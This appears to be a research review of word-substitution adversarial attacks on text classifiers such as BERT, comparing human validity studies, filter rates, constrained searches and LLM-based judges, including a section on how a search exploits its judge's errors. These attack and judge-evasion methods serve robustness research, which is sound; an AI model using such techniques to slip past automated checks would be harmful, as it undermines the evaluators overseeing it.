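Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks, with default settings, on DistilBERT classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp. From the 25,283 successful examples, they took texts of up to 50 words. They surveyed 378 adults, about half of them from a paid crowdsourcing platform. Each participant read five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order and labelled each one positive or negative. Nobody saw both versions of a text at this stage, so the original could not influence how they labelled the altered version.

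The participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The table shows the results by attack. IGA is another variant of the genetic attack, and CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, takes its words from a masked language model. The last two columns come from other questions in the survey.

| Attack | Original label given | Significantly below unaltered text? | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
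|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | No | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | No | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | No | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic | 84.2% | No | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | Yes | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | Yes | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Sememe+PSO | 63.5% | Yes | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | Yes | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | Yes | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | Yes | 60.3% | 2.11 |
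| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | | 21.4% | |

Readers' labels for BAE and CLARE examples matched the original labels only slightly more often than chance. This was true of BAE even with its default similarity check.

A "No" in the third column does not rule out label changes, because the survey collected only 88 labels for IGA and 101 for the faster genetic attack. IGA's 87.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 93%, so the attack could have changed the label of one text in ten without the test detecting it.

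Many texts that kept their label still looked unnatural to readers. Readers suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, although they gave 85.9% of the texts the original label. Across all nine attacks, they rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. When they knew how many words had changed, they could identify 52.4% of the changed words.

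### Allowing for readers' mistakes

Readers also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.2% of the unaltered texts. The 28.1% of altered texts that they labelled differently must therefore include some ordinary misreadings and disputed reviews, so counting all of them as label changes would overstate how often the attacks changed the label.

A simple model can correct for this. Let a be the share of unaltered texts that readers label correctly, m the share of altered texts to which they give the original label, and v the share of altered texts that really keep it. Suppose that the remaining altered texts have switched to the opposite label and that readers are as accurate on altered texts as on unaltered ones. A reader then gives the original label either by reading an unchanged label correctly or by misreading a changed one:

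m = a·v + (1 − a)(1 − v), so v = (m + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

With m = 0.719 and a = 0.888, v is 0.78. An attack with an original success rate of 95% would have a filtered rate of about 74% under the label criterion.

But a text can also lose its label by becoming unclear. If readers simply guess at such texts, half of their guesses will match the original label, and the equation becomes

m = a·v + 0.5(1 − v), so v = (m − 0.5) / (a − 0.5).

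Now v is only 0.56, and the same survey answers imply a much lower filtered rate.

| Treatment of the survey answers | Share that keeps its label | An original rate of 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| Other texts have the opposite label | 78.2% | 74.3% |
| Other texts are unclear and readers guess | 56.4% | 53.6% |

The choice makes little difference for TextFooler, whose 95% becomes 91.5% or 87.9%, but a large one for BAE, whose figure becomes 54.1% or 13.2%. The survey gives some reason to prefer the higher figure for BAE. Readers found its texts about as clear as the average altered text (2.64 compared with 2.60) and suspected them less often, as we would expect if BAE had produced readable sentences that expressed the opposite opinion.

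These conversions assume that the surveyed texts are typical of what the attacks produce, but they differ in at least two ways. The 50-word limit excludes most IMDB and Yelp reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues also spread the sample across bands by the share of words changed, up to 40% for most attacks, instead of sampling at random. About 63% of the labels were for texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. In the original TextFooler paper, the attack on BERT changed an average of 16.7% of the words on MR and 6.1% on IMDB.

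The heavy edits may have done less harm to the result than expected, since the survey found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the original label. Heavier edits did make texts less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. This fits the idea that a dozen clumsy synonyms may preserve a label that one reversed adjective can change.

### Short sentences and full reviews

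Zang and colleagues had obtained similar results on SST-2 a few years earlier. Three workers labelled each text, and the majority label was used. The table shows the original success rates and the share of adversarial examples that kept their label. Each filtered rate is the product of the two. The looser genetic attack accepts more distant words as candidate replacements.

| Victim model | Attack | Original rate | Successes that kept their label | Filtered rate |
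|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Genetic | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44.3% |
| BiLSTM | Genetic, looser | 90.3% | 59.5% | 53.7% |
| BiLSTM | PWWS | 73.3% | 72.0% | 52.8% |
| BiLSTM | Sememe+PSO | 93.8% | 70.5% | 66.1% |
| BERT | Genetic | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49.3% |
| BERT | Genetic, looser | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47.2% |
| BERT | PWWS | 64.6% | 66.5% | 43.0% |
| BERT | Sememe+PSO | 91.2% | 72.0% | 65.7% |

Correcting for the workers' 90.0% accuracy on unaltered sentences, and assuming reversed labels, raises Sememe+PSO's filtered rate against BERT from 65.7% to about 71%.

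With 200 texts per attack, the share of texts that kept their label did not differ significantly among the three attacks at their usual settings, but it was significantly lower for all three than for the unaltered sentences. Loosening the genetic attack's constraints raised its success rate against BERT by 17.3 percentage points before filtering, but the filtered rate fell slightly because label changes more than offset the additional successes. Against the BiLSTM, the filtered rate rose by 9.4 points, so the looser search found more real mistakes there.

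Labels stay the same more often in long texts. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested four attacks on 170 full IMDB reviews, against a classifier based on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Three or four people rated the sentiment of each altered review from 1 to 5, and the label counted as unchanged if their average rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. The last column of the table is again calculated.

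| Attacker | Original rate | Successes that kept their sentiment | Filtered rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92.4% |
| Sememe+PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82.0% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28.3% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35.3% |
| Faster genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 32.9% |

TextFooler's success rate hardly changes. One review shows why a long text can keep its label despite a bad substitution. The reviewer couldn't understand how famous actors had ended up in "one of the dullest movies". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" and Sememe+PSO changed it to "deepest", and either word makes the phrase something like praise. But the rest of the review was still scathing, and the readers gave both versions the most negative rating possible. Someone judging each substitution on its own would reject both versions, even though the classifier was wrong to call the review positive.

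The filtered rates in this table are slightly too high because the analysis left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, whereas Asthana and colleagues counted texts in the middle of the scale as having lost their label. The original rates use all 170 reviews as the denominator, including any the classifier had misclassified before the attack.

### When people do the attacking

The same study tested whether people could write better adversarial examples than the algorithms. First, 43 crowd workers practiced on easier exercises, such as writing a misleading review from scratch. They then replaced words in existing reviews, one at a time, while an interface showed how each change affected the classifier's confidence and highlighted the words that mattered most. They had to try at least 15 substitutions per review.

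With no restrictions on their choice of words, the workers fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews. When they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar, their success rate fell to 49%. A group of language-processing researchers had an even lower success rate under the same rules.

Even the 49% is too high, because many workers failed to follow the rules. Removing the reviews whose sentiment had changed lowers the rate of valid successes to about 28%. The workers could see which words drove the prediction, and probably made changes that altered the sentiment as well.

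This result suggests that valid word substitutions are hard to find, but it does not show that they are rare. The workers averaged 10.9 queries for each successful, sentiment-preserving example, while TextFooler used 515 and Sememe+PSO used about 141,000, more than a person could test. An algorithm can also find a harmless synonym that happens to confuse the classifier but that a person would have little reason to try.

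### What a filter rate of 90% counts

Some published filter rates seem to contradict these results. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a robustness test from five language tasks and discarded roughly nine in ten of the successful examples their attacks produced. The tasks were classifying sentiment (SST-2), spotting duplicate questions (QQP), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

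The examples went through two automatic filters and then two based on human labels. The first filter kept only examples that fooled one of three models and also transferred to the other two. The second removed word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original label.

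The filter rate is the share of successful examples that fail any of these steps. The second column of the table gives the average rate over eight attacks on words or sentence structure. The other columns follow the output of the five word-level attacks through the steps, as a percentage of their successful examples.

| Task | Filter rate, all eight attacks | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Label changed | Kept |
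|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.8 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 93.4 | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 87.1 | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 94.9 | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 96.1 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The paper's abstract attributes the loss of around 90% of examples to changed meanings and misled annotators, but its breakdown shows that more than three quarters of the word-level examples failed an automatic step before any worker saw them. An example that fools only BERT still shows a mistake by BERT, so failing to transfer to other models doesn't make the text invalid. The 15% limit on changed words is also independent of the label, and it allows only one swap in a ten-word sentence.

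On SST-2, 22.4% of the word-level examples reached the workers. At least four workers agreed that the label had changed for 17.5% of these, and fewer than four agreed on any label for 36%. Of the texts they agreed on, 73% had kept their original label, close to the 72% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey.

The agreement is partly a coincidence. One of the five attacks, TextBugger, misspells words, and 95% of its agreed labels were unchanged. TextFooler's share was 63%, compared with 85.9% in the survey. The transfer step may explain this difference. An edit that turns praise into criticism should change the prediction of any competent classifier, while an edit that exploits a quirk of one model often leaves others unaffected. A filter that keeps only transferable examples therefore tends to keep the label changes and discard the classifier's real mistakes.

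Requiring four matching votes also removes some sound texts. On unaltered SST-2 sentences, a qualified worker gave the correct label 89.2% of the time. If the workers' errors were independent, the chance that at least four of five would be right is

0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 = 0.907,

so about 9% of unaltered sentences would fail. On MNLI, where a single worker was right 80.4% of the time, about a quarter would fail. Most of the disagreement over altered texts must still have come from the edits. On SST-2, the workers' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.74 for unaltered sentences and averaged 0.26 for altered ones.

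*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), a larger filtering project on toxic language, shows even more clearly how a removal rate can mislead. The project used 25 attacks that make toxic comments look harmless to a classifier. Replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead" gives a valid example because the comment stays toxic, but changing "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" gives an invalid one because it removes the toxicity.

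The attacks produced 936,742 examples, and people who checked samples of 200 judged 88.5% of the unfiltered examples to be toxic. The filters kept 264,672 examples, or 28.3%. Of those removed, 69% were duplicates, since several of the attacks were near copies of one another. Checks on grammar and naturalness removed about 73,000 more. Many of the attacks could misspell words as well as substitute them, and misspelling rarely changes whether a comment is toxic, so the 88.5% figure would probably be lower for word substitution alone.

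Only the last filter tested the label, keeping a text if two language models both classified it as toxic. It rejected 34% of the texts it received, although human checks suggest that only about 12% of all the texts it received had stopped being toxic. The share judged toxic by humans rose from 88.0% before this filter to 94.2% after it, which implies that roughly three quarters of the rejected texts were still toxic. This fraction is approximate because the samples are small. Many wrong rejections are plausible, however, because a text had to be classified as toxic by both models, and Zhu and colleagues report that one of them was only 76% accurate.

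### How much of the contrast comes from the criterion

Human judges in Zhou and colleagues' pilot found that 18% of TextFooler's successful examples and 12% of BAE's kept their meaning. In the studies that required only the class label to stay the same, 86% to 93% of TextFooler's successful examples and 55% to 82% of BAE's survived. Some of this difference must come from the choice of texts and how the researchers worded their questions.

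BAE is the hardest attack to compare. Its similarity check was apparently much looser in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark than in the study with human attackers, so the texts judged in the two studies probably differed in quality.

The length of the texts could matter almost as much. The share of BAE's examples that kept their label was 27 percentage points higher in full reviews than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' shorter texts. The difference was 18 points for Sememe+PSO and only 2 for the faster genetic attack. The study of full reviews also averaged several ratings per text, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

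Survey design also lets more examples pass when only the label must stay the same. With two classes, readers who guess will choose the original label half of the time, even if an attack has destroyed the text, whereas ratings of meaning have no such minimum. Readers who rate meaning by comparing an altered text with its original can also notice small losses that readers who see only the altered text would not.

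Comparing label and meaning within one survey is the best way to separate the effect of the criterion from these other influences. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed their participants further texts from the same attacks, this time alongside the originals, and asked whether the meaning had survived. The answers were scored as "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4), and the average was 2.11, which is 1.11 above the minimum. Each "yes" is 3 points above the minimum, so at most 1.11 / 3, or 37%, of the answers can have been "yes". Similarly, at most 1.11 / 2, or about 56%, can have been "almost" or better. In the participants' judgment, the label survived 71.9% of the time.

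For TextFooler, at most 49% of the answers about meaning can have been "yes", compared with 85.9% for the label. If only "yes" counts as preserved meaning, the difference in criterion accounts for a gap of at least 37 points, a little over half of the 68 points between the survey's label result and Zhou and colleagues' pilot. If "almost" also counts, the limit rises to about 74% and the minimum gap falls to 12 points. For BAE, the label result was 55.4%, and the limit on preserved meaning is 23% if only "yes" counts and 35% if "almost" does too.

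These label studies concern sentiment, toxicity or pairs of sentences, and none covers AG News, where the meaning filter removed the largest share of successes. A text's topic often stays the same when its meaning changes, so a label survey of AG News might find the widest gap between the number of examples that keep their label and the number that keep their meaning. Readers in that survey would have to choose among four topics instead of two opinions.

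## Making the attack search for valid examples

BERT classified one film review in the MR dataset as negative with 60.8% confidence. The review praised the film's "clever bits" but called the film as a whole only partly satisfying. TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", BERT's prediction switched to positive, and the attack stopped. Many readers would say that "clever smithereens" loses the meaning, so a filter would probably count this review as a failed attack. But the attack had missed a better adversarial example. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler with stricter constraints, it changed "bits" to "traits" instead, and the prediction still switched.

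A filtered success rate measures how often an attack's first success is valid. A constrained search rejects invalid texts during the attack and keeps searching, so it can find valid examples that come later. If the judge made no mistakes, both methods would give a lower bound on the share of texts that have a valid adversarial example, because no practical attack tries every combination of words. The bound from constrained search would usually be higher, but not always, because applying a rule at every step can block a valid text that the attack could only reach through an invalid one.

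Real judges make mistakes. These matter more in a search, where the judge may check hundreds of texts per original, than in a filter, where it checks only one.

### TextFooler with stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues' stricter attack, TFAdjusted, searches in the same way as TextFooler but raises the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.90. It also requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and rejects texts in which the grammar checker LanguageTool finds new errors. The sentence threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because TFAdjusted uses a different encoder, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences.

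The researchers first set the word threshold using crowd workers' ratings of word pairs. They then ran the attack at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten workers rate each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning (a 4 on the five-point scale).

The table compares the two attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
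|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

TextFooler's success rates here are identical to those in Jin and colleagues' original paper, so they probably come from there. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on MR themselves, it succeeded on 91.1% of texts, which makes the fall in success rate on that dataset slightly larger.

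TFAdjusted's altered texts were also harder to spot than TextFooler's. Readers who saw a mix of real and altered MR sentences told them apart 58.8% of the time for TFAdjusted and 69.2% for TextFooler. Guessing would give 50%.

Even with an average rating near 4, individual examples can be rated well below it, so some of TFAdjusted's few successes are probably invalid too. On Yelp, the average itself is just below 4.

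Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time to see which of them stopped the attack.

| Dataset | All constraints | No sentence check | No word check | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% | 5.8% |
| MR | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% | 11.6% |

The word check accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate, and a high sentence similarity threshold does little to reduce it by itself. Without the word check, the attack succeeds on 87.1% of IMDB reviews even though every altered text must reach a sentence similarity of 0.98.

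The grammar checker makes almost no difference. Chiang and Lee showed that it misses many errors, and it works especially poorly on MR, whose texts are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

Chiang and Lee found that many of this attack's swaps only replace a word with another form of itself. Morris and colleagues' opening example is one of these swaps. A review advises readers to skip "the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" flips BERT's prediction. The advice is nearly the same, so BERT made a real mistake, but the example is little evidence of how BERT handles synonyms.

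On ten randomly chosen MR reviews, TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once, on the review with the "clever bits". BERT had been more than 99% confident about eight of the ten originals and was least confident about that one. Ten reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if mild edits mostly changed predictions that were already close.

### Comparing searches under the same constraints

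Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their genetic attack. TextFooler also accepted replacements that were less similar to the original words, so its advantage could have come from a better search or from looser constraints. Morris and colleagues separated these explanations by running both search methods under the same constraints on 1,000 MR texts.

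| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search does slightly better in both cases, so TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints. TextFooler's advantage is speed, since the genetic search needs at least 40 times as many queries.

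The last two rows also help explain why TFAdjusted fails so often. The genetic search used more than 160 times as many queries but found at most 14 additional successes. There were therefore few successful texts to find under these constraints, and TextFooler's search was not stopping much too early.

### Correcting TextFooler's sentence check

Another way to tighten TextFooler, besides raising the thresholds, is to change which texts it compares. The attack compares each new version of a text with the version just before it. The required cosine of 0.878 allows an angle of about 28.6 degrees between the two sentence vectors. In the worst case, two passing steps in the same direction would double that angle and lower the cosine with the original to 0.54, and a third passing step would lower it to 0.07.

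Hauser and colleagues changed the check to always compare the new text with the original, and they also tried higher thresholds. The success rates below are all for attacks on BERT, and the Yelp reviews had fewer than 80 words.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Text used for comparison | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
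| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The published sentence check hardly restricted the attack. Removing it raised the success rate by only 3.8 percentage points on AG News and 0.9 on Yelp. Correcting the comparison, with the thresholds unchanged, lowered the rate by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. The larger fall on AG News is to be expected, because attacks there change more words and so can drift further from the original text.

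Nobody rated the texts that the corrected attack produced, so the 24.95% success rate under the stricter similarity rule may still include many invalid examples.

Hauser and colleagues also gave three other attacks TextFooler's word-similarity threshold of 0.5. On AG News, the success rate of PWWS fell from 64.95% to 16.38%, that of BERT-Attack from 79.43% to 20.72%, and that of BAE from 14.27% to 0.32%. Hardly any of BAE's candidate words were close enough to the original word and also kept the sentence similarity above 0.936.

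These low rates could mean that BERT resists valid substitutions or that the constraints reject too many of them. Hauser and colleagues argue that TFAdjusted's constraints reject too many. Its word threshold of 0.90 is based on average ratings, and their workers' answers showed that some individual swaps below such a threshold are still good. TFAdjusted can never use those swaps, so its success rate may understate how many texts have a valid adversarial example, even if most of the examples it finds are valid.

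### A language model as the constraint

A judge that recognised acceptable swaps directly would avoid this problem. Zhou and colleagues built a small judge model, AVLLM, partly for this purpose. In their constrained search, the attack ranks the words and lists replacements as usual, but AVLLM scores each altered text before it is passed to the victim model. The attack discards any text that scores below the threshold and tries the next candidate.

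The table shows success rates, in percent, for four attacks on BERT. Each cell gives the rate after ordinary filtering at a threshold of 3, taken from the benchmark in the earlier section, followed by the rates with AVLLM inside the search at thresholds of 3 and 4.

| Dataset | A2T | BAE | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7.5 / 38.9 / 7.2 | 1.3 / 40.0 / 29.5 | 7.2 / 36.8 / 21.1 | 5.9 / 43.2 / 36.8 |
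| IMDB | 19.2 / 53.4 / 39.7 | 1.4 / 47.9 / 57.5 | 20.6 / 47.9 / 42.5 | 19.2 / 52.1 / 50.7 |
| MR | 19.6 / 52.0 / 34.0 | 4.9 / 54.0 / 22.0 | 18.4 / 45.0 / 18.0 | 16.0 / 58.0 / 24.0 |
| SST-2 | 19.9 / 50.5 / 15.1 | 2.2 / 82.8 / 60.2 | 16.7 / 45.2 / 38.7 | 17.2 / 68.8 / 51.6 |
| Yelp | 15.2 / 54.0 / 41.0 | 0.5 / 68.0 / 42.0 | 13.6 / 47.0 / 38.0 | 16.8 / 71.0 / 54.0 |

At the same threshold, every attack succeeds far more often when it can keep searching. TextFooler's average success rate over the five datasets rises from 15.0% to 58.6%. BAE's average, which was the lowest after filtering, rises from 2.1% to 58.5%, almost the same as TextFooler's.

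Some of the new examples are clearly better than the old ones. In the restaurant review, BAE had originally changed "Nice atmosphere" to "Nice too". It now changes the phrase to "Great atmosphere", which only makes the compliment a little stronger.

The two experiments were not identical. On AG News, TextFooler's original rate was 93.3% in the benchmark and 100% here, and judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 95 texts. The comparison is cleanest on IMDB, where all four original rates are the same in both experiments and are consistent with the same number of reviews, 73. On those reviews, TextFooler had 14 successes after filtering and 38 with constrained search. For BAE, the number rose from 1 to 35.

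The large improvement for BAE is questionable because the search may have found texts that AVLLM overrated. At Chiang and Lee's average of 0.08 right-sense synonyms per word, BERT would suggest only about three for a 39-word AG News item. That count is probably too low, and a 3 on AVLLM's scale allows more than strict synonyms, but a 40% success rate still seems high for so few good candidates.

### Checking the results with GPT-4

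Zhou and colleagues partly tested this by having GPT-4 judge the examples from the constrained searches and from searches constrained by USE similarity and BERTScore. The figures are averages over the four attacks. "Accepted" is the share of attacked texts with a successful example that GPT-4 also considered valid.

| Constraint | MR, success | MR, accepted | SST-2, success | SST-2, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
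| Default settings | 86.2% | 25.6% | 85.8% | 19.2% |
| USE at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| USE at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| BERTScore at least 0.90 | 42.4% | 14.7% | 44.6% | 16.4% |
| BERTScore at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| AVLLM at least 2 | 74.1% | 27.1% | 76.3% | 26.1% |
| AVLLM at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 61.8% | 42.5% |
| AVLLM at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 41.4% | 33.2% |

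At a threshold of 3, GPT-4 rejected more than a quarter of the successful attacks on MR and almost a third of those on SST-2, although all of these texts had passed AVLLM.

Searching produces more valid examples, but the gain is smaller than AVLLM's scores suggest. By those scores, the average rate for these attacks rose from 14.7% after filtering to 52.3% with the search on MR, and from 14.0% to 61.8% on SST-2. By GPT-4's judgement, it rose from 25.6% to 37.8% on MR and from 19.2% to 42.5% on SST-2. The search therefore multiplied the number of valid examples by about 1.5 on MR and 2.2 on SST-2 according to GPT-4, compared with 3.6 and 4.4 according to AVLLM.

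GPT-4's figures are the fairer measure because the attack never searched against GPT-4. But they are not fully independent, because AVLLM learned from GPT-4's scores, and a text that exploits a weakness in AVLLM may exploit the same weakness in GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues report no human ratings for the constrained searches and don't break down GPT-4's results by attack, so BAE's rise is unconfirmed.

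The rows for USE and BERTScore support the objection to TFAdjusted. Requiring a USE similarity of 0.90 halved the share of MR texts with an accepted example, from 25.6% to 12.9%, and GPT-4 still rejected half of the remaining successes. At 0.95, most successes were valid, but the attack almost never succeeded. A strict similarity threshold thus increases the proportion of successes that are valid largely by preventing the attack from succeeding, including with valid examples. AVLLM at a threshold of 4 has the same problem to a lesser degree, lowering the accepted share on MR from 37.8% to 19.8%.

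Using AVLLM raised the average time to produce a successful MR example from 2.9 seconds with the default settings to 34.1 seconds at a threshold of 3 and 64.9 seconds at a threshold of 4.

### How a search exploits its judge's errors

Suppose that a text has no valid adversarial example, but that the attack can produce k invalid ones that fool the victim model. If the judge wrongly accepts each of these with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

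1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f at 1%, a judge that filters a single invalid example wrongly accepts it 1% of the time. A search that can offer the same judge 50 invalid examples gets at least one accepted 39% of the time, because it can keep trying until the judge makes an error.

AVLLM accepted about 1.3% of BAE's successes on AG News when it filtered them after the attack. If all of those acceptances were mistakes, 38 tries per text would be enough to produce the constrained search's 40.0% success rate, and BAE considers up to 50 replacements for each word. This calculation is only an illustration, because most of a search's candidates don't fool the victim model and similar candidates tend to get similar scores. But it shows that an error rate too small to matter in a filter could account for a large part of a constrained search's success.

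The random variation in AVLLM's scores adds to the problem, because a search presents many nearly identical texts and benefits from each lucky score.

This variation may also explain an odd result in the table for constrained search. On IMDB, raising AVLLM's threshold from 3 to 4 *increased* BAE's success rate from 47.9% to 57.5%. Any text that scores at least 4 also scores at least 3, so an exhaustive search with a consistent judge could never succeed more often at the higher threshold. But the attack isn't exhaustive, and at a threshold of 3 it may accept an early swap that doesn't lead to a successful example, whereas at 4 it has to try something else. The difference is 7 of 73 reviews, which random scores and different search paths could plausibly produce. A misprint is also possible.

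A search can also find systematic errors. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested attacks in which one language model rewrites a text and another judges its similarity to the original. In the simpler of their two attacks, many rewrites were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, but the judge, Llama-3-70B, still scored them highly. On spam messages, this attack had a higher success rate than the more elaborate one, whose rewrites kept more of the content. Comparing success rates alone would therefore have favoured the attack that benefited more from the judge's errors. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a better judge.

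Human raters found a still larger gap in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). BeamAttack replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions or deletes them. It did well on automatic measures, but when people checked a sample of the altered texts, they judged that only 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample came from one dataset, and 96% of it came from attacks on a classifier already trained to resist them, so the edits were probably heavier than usual.

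### Attacks that use large language models

Another way to get valid examples is to start with better candidate words. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked the words in a text by importance and asked a language model, ChatGLM-Pro, for 15 synonyms of each important word that fit the sentence. Their attack, LLM-Attack, also limits word distance and the share of words changed. It requires the same part of speech and a USE similarity of at least 0.9, and it does not change names or pronouns.

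The experiments compared LLM-Attack with TextFooler and BAE on 500 texts from each of three datasets, with BERT as the victim model. The two older attacks ran both with their original settings and with LLM-Attack's constraints.

| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, same constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original settings | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
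| BAE, same constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Two evaluators then labelled successful examples from the three constrained attacks. Their labels matched the original ones for 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of the unaltered texts. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's.

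By this test, LLM-Attack's examples keep their label about as often as ordinary text does. But TextFooler succeeds more often, and multiplying the averages suggests that under the same constraints it still finds examples that keep their label for about 45% of texts, compared with 36% for LLM-Attack and 19% for BAE. LLM-Attack's clearer advantage is that its texts look natural.

All of these figures are rough, because the evaluators' percentages are consistent with a sample of only 46 texts per attack, each read by two people. LLM-Attack's lead over TextFooler on labels is a difference of about ten judgements.

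The constrained TextFooler also succeeds more often here than TFAdjusted did, at 76.0% on IMDB compared with 13.9%. Both attacks use the same search on the same kind of victim model, so the difference probably comes mostly from their thresholds. Constrained search, like filtering, therefore doesn't give a single corrected success rate.

Language models can also rewrite whole passages, which gives them more freedom to keep the meaning than swapping single words does. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared people and language models at rewriting statements to mislead a classifier that detects lies. Both were told to keep the meaning. Other people then rated how realistically each statement followed from a summary of the original. The human rewrites scored below the original statements, so the researchers excluded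 the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 (23.9%). They excluded none of the language models' rewrites, which as a group scored no worse than the originals. This is good evidence that the models were better than people at keeping the meaning, although a group comparison could miss individual rewrites that changed it.

Newer word-substitution attacks still have validity problems, despite better language models. *LBA* (2026) tested an attack on BERT that sees only the predicted class and can make few queries, and used GPT-4o to check the results. Its main measure appears to be the share of altered texts that GPT-4o still assigns to the original class. On MR, this was 66.2% for the new attack and 66.1% for an older one, Texthoaxer, while GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the unaltered texts correctly. Three older attacks scored between 75.5% and 82.1% on AG News, but only 60.6% to 66.1% on MR. If the measure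 does work this way, these results support the expectation that an altered news item keeps its topic more often than an altered review keeps its sentiment.

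## What the lower rates imply for earlier claims about robustness

Papers on word-substitution attacks cited success rates above 90% as evidence that BERT and similar classifiers are fragile. But Hauser and colleagues argued that most of the successes come from bad substitutions, and concluded that BERT is robust.

### The argument that classifiers are fragile

The argument has three premises:

1. Attacks change the prediction on more than 90% of the texts that a classifier gets right.
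2. The altered texts still belong to their original classes, so the new predictions are wrong.
3. A classifier is fragile if small edits can make it misclassify nearly any text.

Attacks reach the high success rates reported in earlier work, at least with loose settings, and independent groups can reproduce some of these rates. Two groups that ran PWWS against BERT on AG News and Yelp got rates within three percentage points of each other.

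Attack papers assumed that the new predictions were wrong, which is less certain. They usually defended this assumption by claiming that the altered texts kept their meaning. That claim is often false, but the assumption only requires the correct label to stay the same. It is best supported for long reviews. TextFooler fooled a RoBERTa classifier on 99.4% of full IMDB reviews, and the rate was still 92.4% after researchers removed the reviews whose sentiment had changed.

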